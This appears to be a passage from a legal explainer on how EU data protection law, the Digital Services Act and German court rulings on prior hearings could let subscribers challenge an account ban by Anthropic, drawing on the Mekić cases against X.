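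A Dutch case shows how a single paying user can use Article 17. In October 2023, X restricted the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, who paid for X Premium, after an automated system wrongly flagged his post criticizing an EU proposal against child abuse material. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, he represented himself in the European Small Claims Procedure and asked for reasons, a proper point of contact and $1.87 in compensation. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had broken Article 17. But because Mekić's posts were public, X couldn't dispute the act's scope the way Anthropic could.

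### Automated decisions and access to data

This argument about scope does not arise under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it covers private chats as well as public posts. Article 22 generally protects people from solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, but the person can then demand human review, give their view and contest the result.

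If a subscriber relied on Article 22, Anthropic could respond that its staff review the automated signals, as it told the user in Georgia. It could also argue that losing a chatbot isn't significant enough for the article to apply. The subscriber in Bologna would find that second argument hard to overcome because she uses Claude only in her private life. A programmer who could no longer earn a living would have a better case.

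Whether a ban reviewed by staff still counts as an automated decision depends on what the reviewers do. In a 2023 case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The EU's Court of Justice held the same year that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If an Anthropic employee confirms a ban for cruelty after glancing at a score, without reading the chats, a court might treat the whole decision as automated.

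Article 15 may be more useful in practice. It gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and, for automated decisions under Article 22, to meaningful information about how the company reached them. The company normally has one month to reply. A banned subscriber could ask for her conversations, any labels or scores attached to her account, and an explanation of how Anthropic used them. She doesn't have to win her appeal first, and she could learn from the reply which rule Anthropic thinks she broke.

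Mekić used these rights too. In a separate case against X, the court ordered the company to explain the automated decision in detail, including the factors behind it, as Pinsent Masons reported. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access to his data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. The restriction had ended by January 2024. A subscriber who needs Claude back within a week can't wait that long, but a formal request is free, and Anthropic may answer it without a lawsuit.

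Companies can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. That could justify keeping secret how a classifier works, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone a copy of their own messages.

The Digital Services Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, but British data protection law gives people a right to see their data. It also still requires companies to provide human review, on request, of significant decisions made solely by automated means, although Parliament loosened the other limits on such decisions in 2025.

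### The German rulings on a hearing

German law may go further and require Anthropic to hear the customer before it closes an account. On 29 July 2021, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in two cases in which Facebook had deleted users' posts about migrants and temporarily blocked their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could set its own speech rules but held that its terms had to guarantee a fair procedure for enforcing them. Facebook could remove a post and inform the user afterward, but before blocking an account it had to tell the user what it planned and why, let the user respond and then decide again.

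Because Facebook's terms promised no such procedure, the court ordered the company to restore the posts and not to block the users for publishing them again. The court allowed companies to skip the advance hearing in narrow exceptional cases if their terms define those cases.

Anthropic's European terms don't guarantee a hearing before a ban either, and their clause allowing immediate bans for a material breach is much broader than a narrow exception. A consumer in Germany could therefore ask a German court to strike down that clause, even though the terms are governed by Irish law.

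Anthropic would reply that the Facebook rulings protected people's freedom to take part in public debate, and that insulting Claude in private contributes nothing to it. That difference might persuade a court to require less of Anthropic. But the rulings also reflect a concern about companies acting on mistaken accusations, which applies to a paid account full of someone's work.

Anthropic would also find it hard to argue that cruelty to Claude is too urgent to wait for a hearing. Claude can end abusive chats while the customer prepares an answer, so a week's delay would do little harm even if Claude can suffer. That week would give the novelist time to send the manuscript before losing access to it.
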